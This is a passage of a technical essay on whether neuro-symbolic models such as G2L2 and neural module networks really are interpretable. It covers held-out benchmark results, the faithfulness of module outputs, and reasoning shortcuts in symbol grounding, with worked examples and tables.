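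The restrictions on vocabulary also make the lexicon much easier to read. With one entry per word, a person can look up "right" and know what it contributes to every question. If "right" could also mean "correct", the reader would have to find out which entry the model used in each sentence, and why. A pronoun such as "it" would be harder still, since its contribution depends on an earlier phrase. Mao and colleagues removed such cases from CLEVR before training. They acknowledge that they made a strong assumption in treating entries as independent of context, and they leave ambiguity to future work. They have therefore shown that a lexicon can be readable when the language excludes many of the words that would be hardest to interpret.

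### What the held-out tests add

If the entries determine the model's behaviour and were learned correctly, G2L2 should be able to answer long questions made of familiar words. Mao and colleagues tested this in 2021. In their "count" test, the only counting questions in the training set were short, such as "How many cubes are there?" The test set had longer ones, such as "How many cubes are both left of the cube and right of the sphere?" In their "depth" test, the training questions identified their target through at most one other object, and the test questions through two.

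They compared G2L2 with four other systems. MAC is a neural network that uses no programs. TbD-Net runs programs whose operations are separate neural networks. NS-VQA is the 2018 system of Yi and colleagues, and NS-CL, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, is G2L2's direct predecessor. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Ordinary test | Count | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.61 | 54.87 | 77.40 |
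| TbD-Net | 98.04 | 63.37 | 53.13 |
| NS-VQA | 98.57 | 81.81 | 50.45 |
| NS-CL | 98.91 | 18.88 | 81.60 |
| G2L2 | 98.25 | 96.76 | 98.49 |

The comparison with NS-CL is the most informative, because NS-CL and G2L2 run their programs in almost the same way and differ mainly in how they turn words into a program. NS-CL's neural parser was trained on counting only in short questions. Given "the number of spheres that are right of the cube", it sometimes produced a program that counted cubes to the right of the cube. In G2L2, the entry for "spheres" contributes the same filter wherever the word appears. The 78-percentage-point gap is good indirect evidence that the learned entries are responsible for G2L2's advantage.

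The same experiments also show that a correct answer reveals little about the program behind it. TbD-Net and NS-VQA share a parser, and only 1.7% of the programs it produced on the depth test were correct, yet NS-VQA answered about half the questions correctly. In discussing NS-CL, Mao and colleagues explain that a program that gets the last filter right may find the right object despite missing earlier steps. Someone who read such a program beside its correct answer would have been reading the wrong reasoning. For G2L2, Mao and colleagues report the accuracy of the answers on these tests but not the accuracy of the programs.

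On SCAN, G2L2 scored 1.00 on every test, but this counts only runs that reached 100% in training, so it excludes the failures described above. In one test, "jump" appeared in training only as a command on its own and had to be used in longer commands at test time. The basic sequence network and the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, both scored 0.00 on this test. The lexicon entries show why G2L2 succeeded. A one-word command that produces JUMP fits the type V, the same type as "run" and "walk", so "jump" can combine with every word that they combine with.

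In the length test, training commands produced at most 22 actions, and test commands up to 48. None of the five baselines for which Mao and colleagues give length scores is above 0.18. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands contain a pattern such as "run around left thrice". That phrase alone produces 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 actions, so it never occurs in training. The test is therefore narrower than its name suggests, because it largely measures whether a model can apply "thrice" to "around left". G2L2's types allow that combination directly.

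The baselines were also weaker than they might have been. They were ordinary sequence networks, some with extra training examples generated from the existing ones. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) lists five neuro-symbolic models that other researchers built for SCAN in 2020 and 2021, but G2L2 was compared with none of them.

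### Good results without a readable lexicon

These benchmarks no longer distinguish G2L2 from other systems. All five systems already scored above 98% on the ordinary CLEVR test in 2021. The G2L2 team made its own count and depth tests, using questions regenerated from about half of CLEVR's templates, so newer models' scores on ordinary CLEVR are not comparable with scores on those tests.

On SCAN, Zhou and colleagues reached 99.7% on the length test in 2022 with code-davinci-002, a language model from the GPT-3 family, without training it on SCAN. Eight examples in their prompts showed the model how to break a command into shorter ones, and 14 more then showed it how to translate those. The 14 were meant to cover the meaning of all SCAN commands, so people put into the prompt much of what G2L2 had to learn. Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 16.2%.

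The language model made 13 errors on the length test, and in seven of them it treated "after" as "and". G2L2 also mishandled "after", but its fault was in a single lexicon entry and applied whenever the word occurred. The language model handled "after" correctly in most commands, and it had no entry that would explain why it failed in a few.

Models trained in the ordinary way still do badly on SCAN's length test. In Fu and Liu's *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), two language models with seven and eight billion parameters were trained on SCAN and scored between 12% and 23% on this test, depending on the method.

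One recent system provides more direct evidence that readable rules can control behaviour. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) combined a small transformer with a library of rules. Each rule has a priority that determines which of two overlapping rules applies first, much as G2L2's S and V determine what "twice" can modify. The system scored 99.59% on the whole of SCAN. Accuracy fell to 71.92% when Noviello and colleagues removed the priorities, and to 0.065% when they changed, by one or two, the number of inputs each rule expected before or after its word. These drops show that the system depends on its rules, but they don't show that its wrong outputs followed the altered rules.

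They also put the intact library in front of each command and trained an ordinary transformer on the result. Its score rose only from 13.58% to 15.86% on the length test and fell from 0.40% to 0.03% on the "jump" test. Reading the library would have given a person an accurate description of SCAN but almost no information about that transformer.

Good results on new combinations of words cannot by themselves show that a model contains human-readable rules. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, rank benchmark accuracy as the weakest evidence for such rules, and tests that deliberately vary the structure of the input as stronger. The strongest evidence is an explicit grammar that accounts for the model's predictions, which must be recovered from the model's internal computations because behaviour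 alone cannot supply it.

Their experiments show why benchmark accuracy comes last. They trained a transformer to infer small artificial grammars from examples, and it answered 95.2% of the benchmark's new questions correctly. They then gave it two rules, one that reversed the order of its inputs and one that preserved that order. In one version of the test, the transformer got none of the commands right when they applied the first rule, then the second, then the first again. When the inner and outer parts of the same commands were posed separately, it answered both correctly in 98.8% of cases.

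G2L2 has an advantage by design, because the grammar a person reads is the one the model uses. However, high scores on long questions do not make its CLEVR vectors easier to read. A readable model can also be inaccurate. Mao and colleagues found the fault in the failed SCAN lexicons, which had V\V/V in place of S\V/V, because those lexicons were as readable as the successful ones.

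## Do named operations do what their names say?

The fault in G2L2's entry for "and" was easy to trace because the operations in SCAN's entries do what their names suggest, but a name doesn't guarantee this. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) mocked AI researchers, himself included, for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names wishful mnemonics. According to Paine's (2009) column of the same title, they describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. McDermott advised renaming UNDERSTAND as "G0034" and then trying to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding (quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021).

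The same renaming turns λx.filter(x, SHINY) into λx.G0034(x, C17), and a reader can no longer tell from the entry that the word narrows down a set of objects. They need G0034's formula to find out what it does. If G0034 is a trained neural network, there may be no readable formula, and the reader then has to test it.

### Programs built from trained networks

In a neural module network, every step of the program can be a small neural network of its own. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, used a standard parser to work out the structure of each question and then assembled a network to match. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the assembled network is

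measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

Attend[red] compares every position in the image with a learned weight vector and produces a heatmap, which should be high wherever there is something red. Attend[circle] should do the same for circles. Re-attend[above] should then move the circle heatmap upwards, combine[and] should keep the places where both heatmaps are high, and measure[is] should turn the result into a yes or no.

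Andreas and colleagues also use the word "should" for most of these modules, and they are right to. Re-attend[above] is a general-purpose two-layer network that could learn to move a heatmap in any direction, or to do something else entirely. The training data consisted of questions, images and answers, with no examples of correct heatmaps. They still expected the modules to specialise, because specialisation "arises naturally from the training objective". Their follow-up system, in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), also learned what its modules do from questions and answers alone.

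The 2015 system could also reach an answer without its program. A separate network received the question but not the image, and the system combined that network's prediction with the modules' prediction. The paper's example is "what color is the bear?", for which "brown" is a reasonable guess even when the image is poor. Guesses like this may well improve accuracy, but they don't appear in the program.

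### Comparing each step with what a person expects

At first, researchers judged modules mostly by looking at a few examples, although one group also asked people to rate how clear the reasoning was. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one behind the SPINE study of word vectors, measured modules systematically in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They call a network module-wise faithful if, given a correct program, every module returns what a person would expect from its name.

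Their example is the sentence "All the dogs are black", with the program

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

When a network checks the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a picture of two dogs, one of them black, find[dogs] should select both dogs and filter[black] should keep one. The counts, 2 and 1, differ, so the sentence is false. A basic module network answered "false", but its find module missed one of the dogs. The network had collapsed finding and filtering into a single step.

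"Faithful" has a slightly different sense here from the one Jacovi and Goldberg gave it. The network's trace accurately records which boxes `find` selected, but the reader wrongly assumes from the operation's name that these boxes contain all the dogs.

The first dataset, NLVR2, pairs a sentence with two photographs, and the network must decide whether the sentence is true. Subramanian and colleagues had experts draw the correct boxes for every find, filter, with-relation and relocate step in 536 examples. With-relation keeps the objects that have a certain relation to another object, and relocate moves from one object to another, such as from a dog to its tongue. The researchers also gave the network correct programs in both training and testing, so parser errors could not affect the results.

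An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each image, and each module gives every box a probability. A box counts as selected if its probability is above 0.5, and it matches an expert's box if their overlap is more than half the area they cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match an expert's box. Recall is the share of the experts' boxes that are matched by a selected box. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

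| Network | Accuracy of answers (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, with no program | 71.7 | – |
| Modules with a flexible count (Layer-count) | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules with a plain sum (Sum-count) | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Modules with a light count (Graph-count) | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, words without context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, find and filter pretrained | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Graph-count with both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 |
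| Highest possible score | – | 0.89 |

The highest possible score is below 1 because the detector doesn't always propose a box that fits the expert's. The modules build on LXMERT, a network that processes the sentence and the photographs together. The network with the flexible count had correct programs to follow and answered almost as accurately as LXMERT, but its steps did little of what their names describe, and this couldn't be detected from its answers.

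How bad 0.11 is depends partly on the scoring. That network's precision and recall both averaged 0.39, but they were rarely high on the same example, so the average F1 was much lower. When Subramanian and colleagues scored each use of a module separately, the flexible network got 0.39 and the best one 0.55, with a maximum of 0.92. A more lenient rule that did not penalise near misses gave 0.25 and 0.62. On every version of the score, the best network is clearly ahead but well short of the maximum.

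Some of the remaining errors are ordinary failures to recognise an object. In one analysis, find[dogs] had an average score of 0.71, but the module scored 0.29 for barbells and 0.05 for safety pins, which are much rarer in the data. A low score can therefore mean either that a module recognises an object poorly or that one module is doing another's work, and only the second fault makes a program misleading to read.

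The second dataset, DROP, has questions about passages of text, many of which require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The modules here spread probability over the words of the passage, and Subramanian and colleagues annotated the correct stretches of text for 215 questions. If qᵢ is the probability that a module gives to the i-th correct stretch, its score is

−Σᵢ log qᵢ

so lower is better. A module that should find one stretch and gives it half of its probability scores 0.69.

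| Network trained with some example programs | Answer score (F1) | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision of module outputs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Some module outputs supervised | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The supervision came from simple rules for guessing which numbers and dates in a passage matter to a question. It applied to two modules, find-num and find-date, but the modules trained alongside them also improved. The score for find fell from 13.7 to 7.6 and the score for filter fell from 16.9 to 10.7, where lower is better. Improving the modules did not reduce accuracy on this dataset.

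The scores of 11.2 and 6.5 are useful for comparing networks, but they are a poor measure of how faithful any one network is. A module's probabilities must sum to 1, so if a passage mentions five touchdowns, even a perfect find[touchdown] would give each only 0.2, for a score of about 8. Subramanian and colleagues report a best possible score for NLVR2 (0.89) but not for DROP, so it is hard to tell how much unfaithfulness is left at 6.5.

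### How work ends up in the wrong module

A module with enough capacity can do work meant for another module. The flexible count module receives the probabilities from the previous step and the visual features of the boxes. It averages the features, weighted by the probabilities, and passes the result through two small networks. If it can work out the number of dogs from the features, it can answer correctly even if the find module hasn't selected the dogs. Training then provides no error signal to correct find, because the answers are already right. In one case, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and count still returned the correct number, three.

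The plain sum adds up the probabilities and has no parameters to train, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing the probabilities that find and filter produce. But detectors often put several overlapping boxes around one object, and the sum counts them all. Twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each also add one nonexistent object to the count. The Graph-count module is a compromise that learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes. It has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual features.

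A module can also get information from words it is not supposed to use. For "red car", the program is filter[red](find[car]), and find is supposed to use only the word "car". But modern language networks give each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" may also encode that the car is red. Find can then select only the red cars, and filter has no effect. In one photograph, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas. The sentence also contained the word "eating", and Subramanian and colleagues think the module was in effect searching for eating llamas, of which there were none. When they blanked out all the words that a module was not supposed to use, find selected the llamas.

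A missing operation has a similar effect. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, the program find-max-num(find[touchdown]) collects all the touchdowns and then picks the one with the largest number. Without find-max-num, only find[touchdown] remains. The correct answer is still the longest touchdown, so training pushes find to select only that one. A network without sorting and comparison modules failed to select a two-yard touchdown that find should have included. Its faithfulness score was 8.4 (lower is better), which Subramanian and colleagues describe as a significant deterioration. They must be comparing it with the supervised network's 6.5, since the unsupervised one scored 11.2.

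Adding an operation can also reduce faithfulness if the operation is powerful enough to replace the whole program. On DROP, Subramanian and colleagues tried a module called extract-answer, which predicts the answer directly from the passage. In networks trained without example programs, removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Some questions need reasoning that the other modules can't express, so the network could answer them correctly only by using this opaque step.

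The best NLVR2 network combined the light count module and the blanked-out words with a third remedy, pretraining find and filter on questions from another dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?" That dataset has labelled objects, so training could reward the two modules for selecting the right boxes as well as for the right answer. Together the three remedies raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

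The evidence is mixed on whether networks with more faithful modules cope better with unfamiliar questions. If they do, developers have a reason to want them even if nobody reads the programs. On NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues tested three networks on programs that were longer than those in training, used filter more often, or combined filter and with-relation for the first time. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. On DROP, they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than". Supervising the module outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

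The DROP result probably occurred because the new questions depended on the outputs that supervision had corrected. If earlier steps have learned to pass on only the largest number, a later step can't find the smallest. The NLVR2 result is also a reason not to judge G2L2's operations by its high scores on long questions.

### Checking the steps of newer systems

In many newer systems a large language model writes the steps, and the names need checking just as much. The clearest example of McDermott's point is the method in *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024). It shows a language model traces of an imaginary Python program, with function names, descriptions and types but no code, and the model then writes a similar trace for a new question. For example, to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the model writes that it is calling sport_for('scored a touchdown') and that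 the function returned 'American football'. No such function exists, so the name is only a label on text that the model generated.

Cohen and Cohen nevertheless found the labels fairly reliable. They call a step modular if its output depends only on its stated inputs, not on anything else in the trace. By this definition, find[car] is not modular when its word vector contains "red". An automatic test showed that most of the steps in their tasks were modular. When they asked the model for single steps in isolation, it got more than 90% right on average across 16 kinds of step from six tasks. Most wrong final answers also had a wrong step that a person could identify. In the rest, every step looked correct and the model had apparently inferred the wrong procedure from its examples, so checking one step at a time would have missed the error.

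*Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) takes a similar approach to extracting values from clinical texts and calculating with them. A model with seven billion parameters writes its reasoning in a partly fixed format, and automatic audits look for patterns that suggest an error. The audits found meaningful classes of likely errors. The paper also states that there is no general, scalable way to verify that a language model has followed the reasoning strategy in its instructions. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses a language model to translate free-form reasoning into a small formal language, so that a program can check calculations and the form of each deduction. Another language model audits steps that depend on common sense. These checks can catch a bad argument, but they apply only to the argument as written and translated. The original model may have reached its answer another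 way.

Other recent work examines programs that call visual models. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) uses the intermediate variables of such programs to evaluate reasoning step by step, on the grounds that code is "inherently verifiable and evaluable". That is true of arithmetic and the order of the steps, but not of a line of code that calls a neural network to identify what is in a picture. In an NLVR2 example from *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), one line calls a visual model to check whether a laptop in the left photograph is standing like a tent. For the same line of code, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.36 before further training and 0.71 afterward.

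A step can also return the right output without influencing the answer. Comparing outputs with a person's labels will not reveal this, but changing the output and checking whether the answer changes can. *Vis2State* (2026) does this for a system that first describes the objects, relations and constraints in a picture and then generates a program to work with that description. Its tests on altered descriptions provide evidence that the programs use them. These tests don't show whether the original descriptions are correct, so a reader who wants to rely on a trace also needs the comparison with a person's labels.

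### Operations that cannot drift

G2L2's designers can reply to the 2020 study that they wrote filter and count themselves, as formulas that training can't change. Mao and colleagues said that the same executor in NS-CL works "in a symbolic and deterministic manner", and that this makes the trace transparent. They keep the design in their recent article on neuro-symbolic concepts, where one part of the executor classifies objects and fixed modules handle the logic.

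A person can check a fixed operation by reading its formula once, and the result holds for every training run and every picture. The check is still worth making, because a careful reader can find discrepancies without running any experiments. Count sums probabilities, so it can count an extra object when many small scores add up to one. Relate and query each pick out a single object before doing what their names describe. The table of operations in G2L2's supplement describes exist as checking whether a set is empty, which is the reverse of how the model uses it.

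One result suggests that fixed operations are also more reliable in practice. Mao and colleagues removed 90% of the training questions that contained "right" and kept only short ones. TbD-Net ("transparency by design"), which uses trained modules, then correctly answered 49.92% of the test questions with that word. It failed even when its parser supplied the correct program. NS-VQA, which uses the same parser with symbolic operations, scored 99.80%. So TbD-Net could have a correct, readable program and still not look to the right. NS-VQA had also learned from labelled objects, which complicates the comparison, but G2L2 reached 98.59% without such labels.

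Fixed formulas fully remove one of the causes that Subramanian and colleagues identified, an over-powerful count operation. G2L2's count receives only a list of scores, so it can't use the picture to correct for a poor filter.

G2L2 also blocks the leak between words, but it does this by using the same vector for a concept in every question and computing the object vectors from the picture alone. The word "red" therefore can't influence the test for CUBE in "red cube". Each object's vector does include features of the whole image, so an object's score can depend on what else is in the picture. But it can't depend on the question, so the test for CUBE can't begin filtering by colour when a question asks for it.

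An operation's name can also mislead when the operation a word needs is missing. G2L2 has eight operations for pictures, and none of them compares the members of a set. If it were trained on questions with the word "tallest", the closest available template would be the one for adjectives, λx.filter(x, TALLEST), which treats being tallest as a property of a single object, like being shiny. Since the object vectors contain information about the whole image, training could produce a vector for TALLEST that gives a high score to an object when nothing else in the picture is taller. The comparison would then take place inside the vector, under the name "filter". If the picture contained a sphere taller than every cube, the program for "the tallest cube" would select the cubes and then give none of them a high score. This weakness doesn't show up on CLEVR because G2L2's operations come from the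 language in which CLEVR's questions were written.

Filter's formula also has a learned part, the score for the concept. The filter module in the 2020 study has nearly the same form, multiplying the incoming probability by a learned score for the word and the box. Most of that network's other operations for NLVR2, such as equal, exist and intersect, were fixed formulas, and count was nearly fixed too when it used the plain sum. Faithfulness was still only 0.28, so fixed arithmetic does not ensure that the scores going into it are right. G2L2 need not do as badly, because photographs are much harder than CLEVR's simple shapes and the 2020 network's scores could draw on the whole sentence.

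In G2L2, the risk therefore lies in the concepts rather than the operations. If the vector for SHINY were wrong, filter would still work correctly, but the trace would list the wrong objects as shiny.

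## Can correct answers alone fix what a symbol means?

G2L2 learns from answers alone and gets about 98% of its CLEVR questions right, but that accuracy doesn't guarantee that SHINY picks out the shiny objects. A wrong vector lowers accuracy only if it leads to a wrong answer on some question. If two meanings of SHINY give the same answer to every training question, training can't distinguish them, and the model may learn the wrong one, an error known as a reasoning shortcut.

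### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the problem with a self-driving car. A neural network looks at a dashboard-camera image and decides whether it shows a pedestrian and whether it shows a red light. A fixed rule then chooses the action:

stop if and only if PEDESTRIAN or RED LIGHT

The training data pair each image with the correct action, "stop" or "go", but don't label what is in the image. Suppose the network swaps the two symbols, so that RED LIGHT comes on for pedestrians and PEDESTRIAN for red lights. The car still stops whenever it should. The network could also merge them, turning on RED LIGHT in both cases and never using PEDESTRIAN. Neither network makes errors in training, so training would not correct either one. This can happen even though the rule is correct and the labels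 contain no mistakes. More data would not help, even if the images covered every combination of pedestrians and lights.

Someone who inspects this car's decisions will be misled. When a pedestrian is in the road and there is no red light, the trace shows that the symbol RED LIGHT came on and that the car therefore stopped, exactly as the rule was written.

The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the symbols. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance with the same trained network and a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when people are in the road. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have a similar problem, because it would apply to whatever the network reports as PEDESTRIAN.

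As Marconato and colleagues point out, a shortcut is harmless if people only want correct actions in familiar conditions. It matters to anyone who reads the symbols or uses them for something else, and interpretable models are built so that people can read their symbols.

### Counting the meanings that fit

The formal account uses two functions. Let g stand for the true concepts in an image, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and c for the concepts that the network reports. The function α takes g to c, and so describes how the network reads the world. The function β takes c to an answer. In the car, β is the traffic rule. If the network reads every image correctly, α(g) = g. A reasoning shortcut is any other α for which

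β(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every g that occurs in training

where β\* is the correct rule. The requirement covers only the final answers, like G2L2's training formula.

This makes it possible to count the shortcuts in a small task. The car's two symbols have four combinations. Only one (no pedestrian, no red light) means "go", so the network has to read it correctly. The other three all mean "stop", so the network can report any of them in place of another and still give the right answer. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to read the images that always lead to the right answer, and 26 of them are shortcuts that misread some images.

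The count assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn any of these readings. It shows what training permits, but not how likely each outcome is. Some readings may be much easier to learn than others, and the correct one may be among the easy ones.

Other training data can remove shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It must read a given digit the same way each time, but it could still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and get both sums right. There are ten ways to get the first sum and six to get the second, so 60 combinations of readings fit. Adding two more examples leaves only the correct one. With 5 + 5 = 10, the network must read 5 correctly. With 5 + 3 = 8, it must also read 3 correctly, and the original sums then fix 4 and 2.

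Asking a different kind of question about the same digits can also help. Training on several tasks that share their concepts is equivalent to training on one task with all the rules combined, so a reading has to satisfy every rule. Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product of each pair as well as the sum. Four readings then fit, not only the correct one as they write. The network can still swap 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the numbers. A third question, whether the first number is larger than the second, would exclude the swaps. The number of readings then falls from 60 to 4 to 1, although the network sees the same two pairs of images.

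### When only cubes are called shiny

The same thing can happen to a word in a lexicon. Suppose, as an invented example, that pictures contain only shiny cubes, dull cubes, shiny spheres and dull spheres. The model already has a correct vector for CUBE. The word "shiny" occurs in many training questions, but always in the phrase "shiny cube".

The program for that phrase is filter(filter(scene(), CUBE), SHINY). The inner filter gives every sphere a score of 0, and the outer one multiplies this by the sphere's shininess score. The result is 0 whatever that score is. The answers therefore fix SHINY for both kinds of cube and leave it open for both kinds of sphere, so four meanings fit equally well:

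| What SHINY picks out | Shiny cube | Dull cube | Shiny sphere | Dull sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny things (intended) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shiny cubes only | yes | no | no | no |
| Shiny cubes and all spheres | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Shiny cubes and dull spheres | yes | no | no | yes |

Anyone reading the lexicon would see λx.filter(x, SHINY) in all four cases. Test questions wouldn't reveal the difference either if they also used "shiny" only for cubes.

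In a real model, CUBE might give spheres a score of 0.1 instead of 0. The model's shininess scores for spheres would then slightly affect the answers, so training would adjust them. But it would move them in whichever direction improved the count of shiny cubes, regardless of whether the spheres were shiny.

The remedy is to ask about spheres. If the vector for SPHERE is also correct, the question "How many shiny spheres are there?" gives these answers:

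| What SHINY picks out | One shiny sphere | One dull sphere | One shiny and two dull spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny things (intended) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shiny cubes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shiny cubes and all spheres | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shiny cubes and dull spheres | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A picture of one shiny sphere eliminates two of the four meanings, and a picture of one dull sphere eliminates one of the remaining two, leaving only the intended meaning. The picture in the last column is enough by itself to identify the intended meaning, because each meaning gives a different count. The yes-or-no question "Are there any shiny spheres?" about that same picture would eliminate just one meaning, "shiny cubes only", because the other three all give "yes".

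Even without such questions, the model might learn the intended meaning, because it learns its object vectors from all the questions together. If questions about the material of spheres lead it to give shiny spheres and shiny cubes similar vectors, a SHINY vector that works for cubes will probably work for spheres too. In that case, the other questions and the network's design have supplied information missing from the questions about shiny cubes.

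### When the program is learned too

The car's rule and the program for "shiny cube" were both fixed. In G2L2 the program can also vary, because Mao and colleagues set out to learn the lexicon entries and the grounding of the concepts jointly. A wrong entry can then compensate for a wrong concept. If "shiny" and "cube" occurred only in the phrase "shiny cube", G2L2 could give "shiny" an empty entry and learn a CUBE vector that picks out shiny cubes. It would still answer every question correctly, but a reader would misunderstand both words.

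Failures of this kind are joint reasoning shortcuts, which Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) define in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. In their main example, which also uses handwritten digits, the model is meant to read two digits, add them and determine whether the sum is odd. Because the answer depends only on whether each digit is odd or even, the network could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still answer correctly, even with the correct rule built in.

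A model that also learns the rule can go wrong in more ways. Suppose the training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. The model can reduce each digit to 0 or 1 and subtract the second from the first. This gives 0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1, which are all correct. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives 0 − 1 = −1, which is wrong. The concepts and rule it has learned are much simpler than the intended ones.

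To define success, Bortolotti and colleagues introduce the idea of intended semantics. Each learned concept must correspond to exactly one true concept, but the model may list the concepts in a different order and use different names for their values, as long as the renaming is one-to-one. The learned rule must then undo these changes before it applies the correct rule. If r stands for the reordering and renaming,

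α(g) = r(g) and β(c) = β\*(r⁻¹(c))

A model that reads every 4 as "8" and every 8 as "4" meets this definition of the intended semantics if its rule also swaps them. This is like renaming SHINY as C17. A person would need to compare the model's symbols with labelled examples to find the right names, but could then recover the meaning exactly. If the model has merged all the even digits, renaming can't separate them again. A joint shortcut is any pair of α and β that fits the training data perfectly without having the intended semantics.

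For a small version of the parity task, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 111,000 with a learned one. They say the digits run from 0 to 4, but 63 is the right count for the four digits from 0 to 3. With the fixed rule, the network must either keep every digit's parity or reverse every digit's parity, and each option allows 2⁴ = 16 readings, for a total of 32. Letting the model exchange the two positions doubles the total to 64. One of these is the intended reading, and the other 63 are shortcuts.

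Most of the 111,000 shortcuts are duplicates whose rules differ only for concept values that the network never produces. Without the duplicates, about 127 remain, twice as many as with a fixed rule. The gap grows as the task gets larger. In the largest version they counted, there are about 262,000 shortcuts with a fixed rule and 4.2 million with a learned one, again without duplicates.

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove when correct answers are enough. Suppose that a task has no joint shortcuts in which the network reads each combination of true concepts in one definite way. Then every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended semantics, provided that three conditions hold:

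- The input always determines the true concepts. A photograph too dark to show whether an object is shiny would break this condition.
- The true concepts always determine the answer.
- Hedging doesn't pay. If two readings lead to different answers, splitting the probability between them must not make the model more confident of an answer than it could be by choosing one reading.

The last condition matters for a model like G2L2, whose count operation adds up scores. If every training picture had one shiny cube and one dull cube, a vector that gave every cube a shininess of 0.5 would always return the correct count of 1 shiny cube. Its counts would be wrong for pictures with other mixtures of cubes.

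The proof also requires a perfect fit, which real models seldom reach. Marconato and colleagues describe a related result for imperfect models that apply the same concept network to each of k inputs. It requires that k copies of one value never give the same answer as k copies of another. Sums of two digits meet this condition, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but parity does not. The concept error rate is then at most about a constant times the k-th root of the answer error rate. With two inputs, a model that gets 1% of answers wrong could get roughly 10% of concepts wrong. The guarantee weakens as more concepts contribute to each answer. The training data must also include examples with repeated values, as the 60 readings of the two sums show.

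Bortolotti and colleagues tested several models to see whether joint shortcuts occur in practice. Of the three in the table, DeepProbLog is given the correct rule, while the other two learn both the rule and the concepts. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect. To score a learned rule, the researchers fed it the correct concepts, reordered and renamed to match the model's own as closely as possible.

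| Task | Model | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog, correct rule given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | DPL\*, a variant that learns its rule | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Parity of the sum | DeepProbLog, correct rule given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| | DPL\* | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
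| Class of a CLEVR picture | DeepProbLog, correct rule given | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| | DPL\* | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

When trained only on the answers to sums, the models learned to recognise digits almost perfectly. This task has no shortcuts when the model processes each digit separately and the training data include every pair. On parity, two of the three models answered just as accurately, but all three learned poor concepts. DeepProbLog did so even though it had the correct rule, and G2L2's fixed operations would not by themselves prevent the same problem.

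In a separate experiment, the concept bottleneck learned parity from digit pairs that never had an even digit followed by an odd one. It scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. Guessing would have scored far higher on the missing kind, so the network had evidently learned a rule that was systematically wrong for those pairs.

The CLEVR rows look like direct evidence about G2L2, but the task was very different. Each picture had a single label, which was one of three classes:

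- a large cube and a large cylinder
- a small metal cube and a small sphere
- a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere

Six of CLEVR's eight colours don't appear in these definitions, so training on the labels didn't require the models to distinguish red from green. The low scores for concepts reflect how little information three class labels provide about CLEVR's objects. A model trained on detailed questions about the same objects might do better.

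### Checking a task before training

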